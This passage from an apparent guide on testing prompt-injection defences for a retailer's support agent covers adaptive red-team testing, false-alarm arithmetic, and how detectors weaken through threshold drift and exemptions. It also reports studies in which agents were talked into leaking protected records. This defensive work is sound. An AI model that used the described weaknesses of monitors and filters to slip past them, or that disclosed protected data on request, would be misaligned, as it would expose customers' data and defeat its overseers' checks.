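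For each run, the testers should record whether a check raised an alarm, whether the model followed the instruction, what data the agent retrieved and what data left the system. *AgentShield* similarly separates detection from attack success, since an alarm may go off during an attack that fails. The testers should also record when each alarm went off, because an alarm raised after the data has left can help an investigation but does not prevent the theft.

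### Testers who adapt to the defence

Fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, so the retailer also needs skilled testers who know its rules and thresholds and can change their attacks after each failure. Zorz reports that ready-made attacks succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts, on average, against two small models hardened in *PIPETTE*. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks chosen because they were weak spots.

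More effort usually finds more weaknesses. In a three-week Gray Swan contest, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% between models, and participants kept finding new successful attacks at a roughly constant rate until the end. The contest covered older models, but any test that ends when the budget runs out can miss weaknesses that more effort would find. A report that testers found nothing therefore means little unless it also states how many attempts they made and how much time they had.

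The report should also give an attacker's chance of success after different numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives results on one benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score. For a shop whose customers can open as many tickets as they like, the figure for 100 attempts is more useful.

Testers should try to cause a loss that matters to the retailer, such as getting an invented customer's address sent to an outside inbox. If they can mislead the model but can't obtain any data, the limits on its tools are working.

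### How many alerts are real

Most of a filter's alerts are false when attacks are rare, as with the wording rules on support tickets. Suppose a much larger company's agents read 100,000 tool outputs a day, 10 of them injected. A filter with 60% detection and 1% false alarms would produce

10 × 60% = 6 true alerts and 99,990 × 1% ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Only about 0.6% of the alerts would be real. Staff would need almost 17 hours a day to read all the alerts at a minute each. Perfect detection would only raise the number of real alerts to 10, so the company would gain more from reducing false alarms. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.006%.

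The retailer's agent reads only about 400 outputs a day, so the same filter would raise about four false alerts a day, which staff can easily read. But if attacks were equally rare, one would arrive every 25 days. The filter would catch one about every six weeks, and staff would see roughly 170 false alerts for each attack it caught. They could start with alerts from conversations in which the agent also hit a limit, such as a refused query or a withheld reply, because two unusual events together are better evidence of an attack than one alone.

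Standard tests understate how many false alerts a detector raises for every true one, because attacks are much more common in the tests than in ordinary work. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test items, and none varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2% of sessions were hijacked, a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.879 would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The figure would be about 7.5 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and about 25 if they were all difficult.

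### How many tasks false alarms stop

False alarms also add up over a task. If a task reads five outputs and errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate stops

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% of tasks.

With two lookups per conversation, the retailer would lose about 2% of its harmless conversations, or four a day.

Liu's measurements allow a rough check on the assumption that false alarms are independent. Wolf Defender flagged 0.9% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, and the tasks averaged about 3.5 outputs. If false alarms were independent, it would stop 3.1% of tasks, which matches Liu's result. ProtectAI v2 flagged 66.9% of the harmless τ-bench outputs, so the formula predicts that it would stop about 92% of tasks, but it stopped 80.3%. The formula therefore seems accurate enough for a filter with few false alarms. It overestimates how many tasks a filter with many false alarms will stop, probably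 because the false alarms cluster in the same tasks and some tasks have fewer outputs than others.

The estimate covers only one filter. If each of four checks wrongly stopped a different 2% of conversations, together they would wrongly stop 8%, so the decision to release the agent should depend on the share of conversations wrongly stopped when all the checks are on.

### Retrieval and disclosure

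Testing only the agent's replies can miss a serious fault. In *SwarmLeak*, Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often agents retrieved protected data and how often they disclosed it. They wrote 24 fictional workplace group chats set in healthcare, law, finance and software engineering. In each chat, the agent could look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name and record number, but was instructed not to post them. An attacker posing as a colleague tried to persuade the agent to post them anyway. The attacker was always played by the model GLM 5.2. Five models were tested as the agent in 336 runs each, half with one attacker and half with four working together.

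GLM 5.2 also served as one of the five agents. Against a single attacker, it retrieved protected data in 64.3% of its 168 runs but disclosed any in only one. Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B disclosed nothing and retrieved protected data in only about 10% of runs. GLM 5.2 had protected data in its prompt in most runs and could have leaked it in any later reply, yet the two models look almost equally safe if the test counts only disclosures. In one recorded conversation, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning looked up the record, withheld it in two replies and posted all five fields in the next.

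The agents in this experiment were allowed to read the record for their work, so retrieving it was not itself a failure. The retailer's agent also has to read the verified customer's record. If it retrieves anyone else's, the row restriction has failed, even if the content check then holds the reply. Counting these retrievals reveals the fault before an attacker finds a way past the content check.

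Disclosure varied widely between models. With a single attacker, the share of runs with a leak ranged from 0% for Muse Glimmer to 99.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at 58.9%. Replacing the single attacker with a team that had the same computing budget never raised the share, and lowered it by at most 14.3 percentage points. The retailer should therefore focus on testing the exact model it plans to use.

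The percentages don't transfer to a support agent. All five models were open-weight, the attacks came through conversation instead of a planted record, and the only defence was the instruction not to post the fields. The attackers also had to stay within the facts of each scenario, so Farajidizaji and colleagues think real attackers might do better.

### What a clean result can rule out

Muse Glimmer's 336 runs without a leak do not prove that its leak rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no leak is

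(1 − p)³³⁶.

A model that leaks in 0.9% of runs (p = 0.9%) would still pass the whole test about 5% of the time. Farajidizaji and colleagues therefore say that the result cannot rule out a leak rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that level, n clean runs rule out rates above roughly 3/n. The retailer would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a leak rate above 0.1%, and 50,000 harmless outputs without an alarm to show that a filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.006%.

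At GLM 5.2's leak rate of 1 in 168, an attacker who kept starting again would have a 50% chance of at least one leak after about 117 independent attempts. That rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single leak. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 3.3%.

When ordinary code enforces a limit, reading the code can provide stronger evidence than thousands of test runs. A programmer can read half a dozen fixed lookups and confirm that each includes the verified customer's number. Nobody can inspect a model this way, so claims about its behaviour have to rest on sampled runs.

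### FrontierBreach and reading a vendor's benchmark

A retailer that can't afford thousands of runs may look to published comparisons of models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, measures attacks on agents doing long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added attacks based on methods its researchers had found in real products. The attackers' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to a system. PromptArmor ran each case five times on each model.

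| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |

Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases on average across the original 21 models. PromptArmor has since added another model. Newer versions are not always safer. Grok improved greatly from version 4.5 to 4.7, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3.

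PromptArmor sells assessment and monitoring of the AI in other companies' products, so it benefits when agents look dangerous. It also presents its attacks' high success rates against leading models as an advantage over other benchmarks. That is reasonable for a test meant to find weaknesses, but a benchmark built to achieve high success rates cannot measure how often an ordinary attack succeeds. The 7.6% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the retailer's own risk with GPT-6 Astra.

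The comparison between models is more useful, because PromptArmor has less reason to favour one developer than to make agents in general look risky. Large gaps, such as 10% against 50%, probably reflect real differences between the models. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 is too small to show a difference, since it is smaller than either model's 95% margin of error (3.8 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.2 for Claude Fable 5.2). The real margins may be wider if PromptArmor treated five runs of the same case as independent.

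A benchmark of this kind can help the retailer decide which models to test, but it can't replace the test because it didn't include the retailer's fixed lookups and exit checks.

### What to log after release

Once the agent is serving customers, the retailer needs records from which someone can reconstruct what happened in a conversation:

- For each tool output, the software logs the tool, the fields, the version of each rule or detector, its score and the action taken.
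- For each query, it logs the database login, the number of rows and the customers they belong to.
- For each outgoing message, it logs the destination, the result of the content check and any link that the software removed.
- For each alert, it logs who opened it, how long that took and what they decided.

The version numbers show which version of a rule produced a verdict, even if someone has edited the rule since. The logs will contain customer data, so the retailer should limit who can read them and delete them on a schedule. Customer numbers are enough for most entries, and the software needs to keep the full text only where a check fired.

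### When to run the tests again

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day, and several ordinary changes can make it out of date:

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | All attacks and all harmless tasks |
| A new tool | Direct tests of its permissions and exits, then the attacks that could use it |
| A new record field or output format | Harmless outputs with the new field, and attacks planted in it |
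| A new rule, threshold or exemption | The held-back attacks and the harmless outputs |

Abbasi and colleagues showed that new tools can make a detector trained on old ones much less accurate. They tested this by hiding tool names from several trained detectors. When they hid every name, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When they hid about half, the detectors that relied on tool names no longer did better than a simple one that ignored them. A retailer that adds one tool to its existing six will see a much smaller effect, but it should check the detector's threshold on its own traffic.

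Raising a detector's threshold until the number of alerts looks normal again can make it miss most hijacked sessions. When Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds this way for unfamiliar tools, one detector caught only 12% to 27% of the hijacked sessions.

A new output format needs a test even if the data is the same. PIGuard's false alarms fell when Liu removed the field labels, so changing how the lookup tool lays out a record may change the false-alarm rate even if the rules don't change.

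Some changes happen without the retailer's involvement, for example when a supplier updates a model but keeps its name. The retailer can ask for a fixed version if the supplier offers one. Either way, it can test the system every week with a small set of attacks and harmless tasks.

### Signs of a failing defence

**When a rule stops firing**, attacks may have stopped, or the rule may no longer be receiving any text. A programmer may have renamed the courier-note field or added a lookup that bypasses the gate. False alarms help distinguish the two cases. If a rule normally flags 0.3% of genuine tickets and 200 arrive each day, a working rule has only about a one in 4,500 chance of going two weeks without an alert. For rules that almost never fire on real customers, the retailer can put a harmless test phrase in an invented customer's note and have the software look up that customer every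 morning, so that a missing alert reveals a broken check.

A rule weakens gradually as staff add exemptions. They may exempt a phrase because a customer complained, then a whole field because it caused too many alerts, then a supplier whose product descriptions kept getting held. Each decision may be sensible, but together they may leave little for the rule to check. Every exemption should have an owner, a reason and an expiry date, and the testers should run the held-back attacks with the live exemptions in place.

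The retailer may not notice that staff are not reading alerts, because the dashboard still shows a working filter. It can track how many alerts staff leave unopened for more than a day and how many they clear within a few seconds. It can also occasionally add a fake attack to the queue and see whether anyone reports it. If staff clear it along with the false alarms, the retailer should reduce the number of false alarms before spending money on more training.
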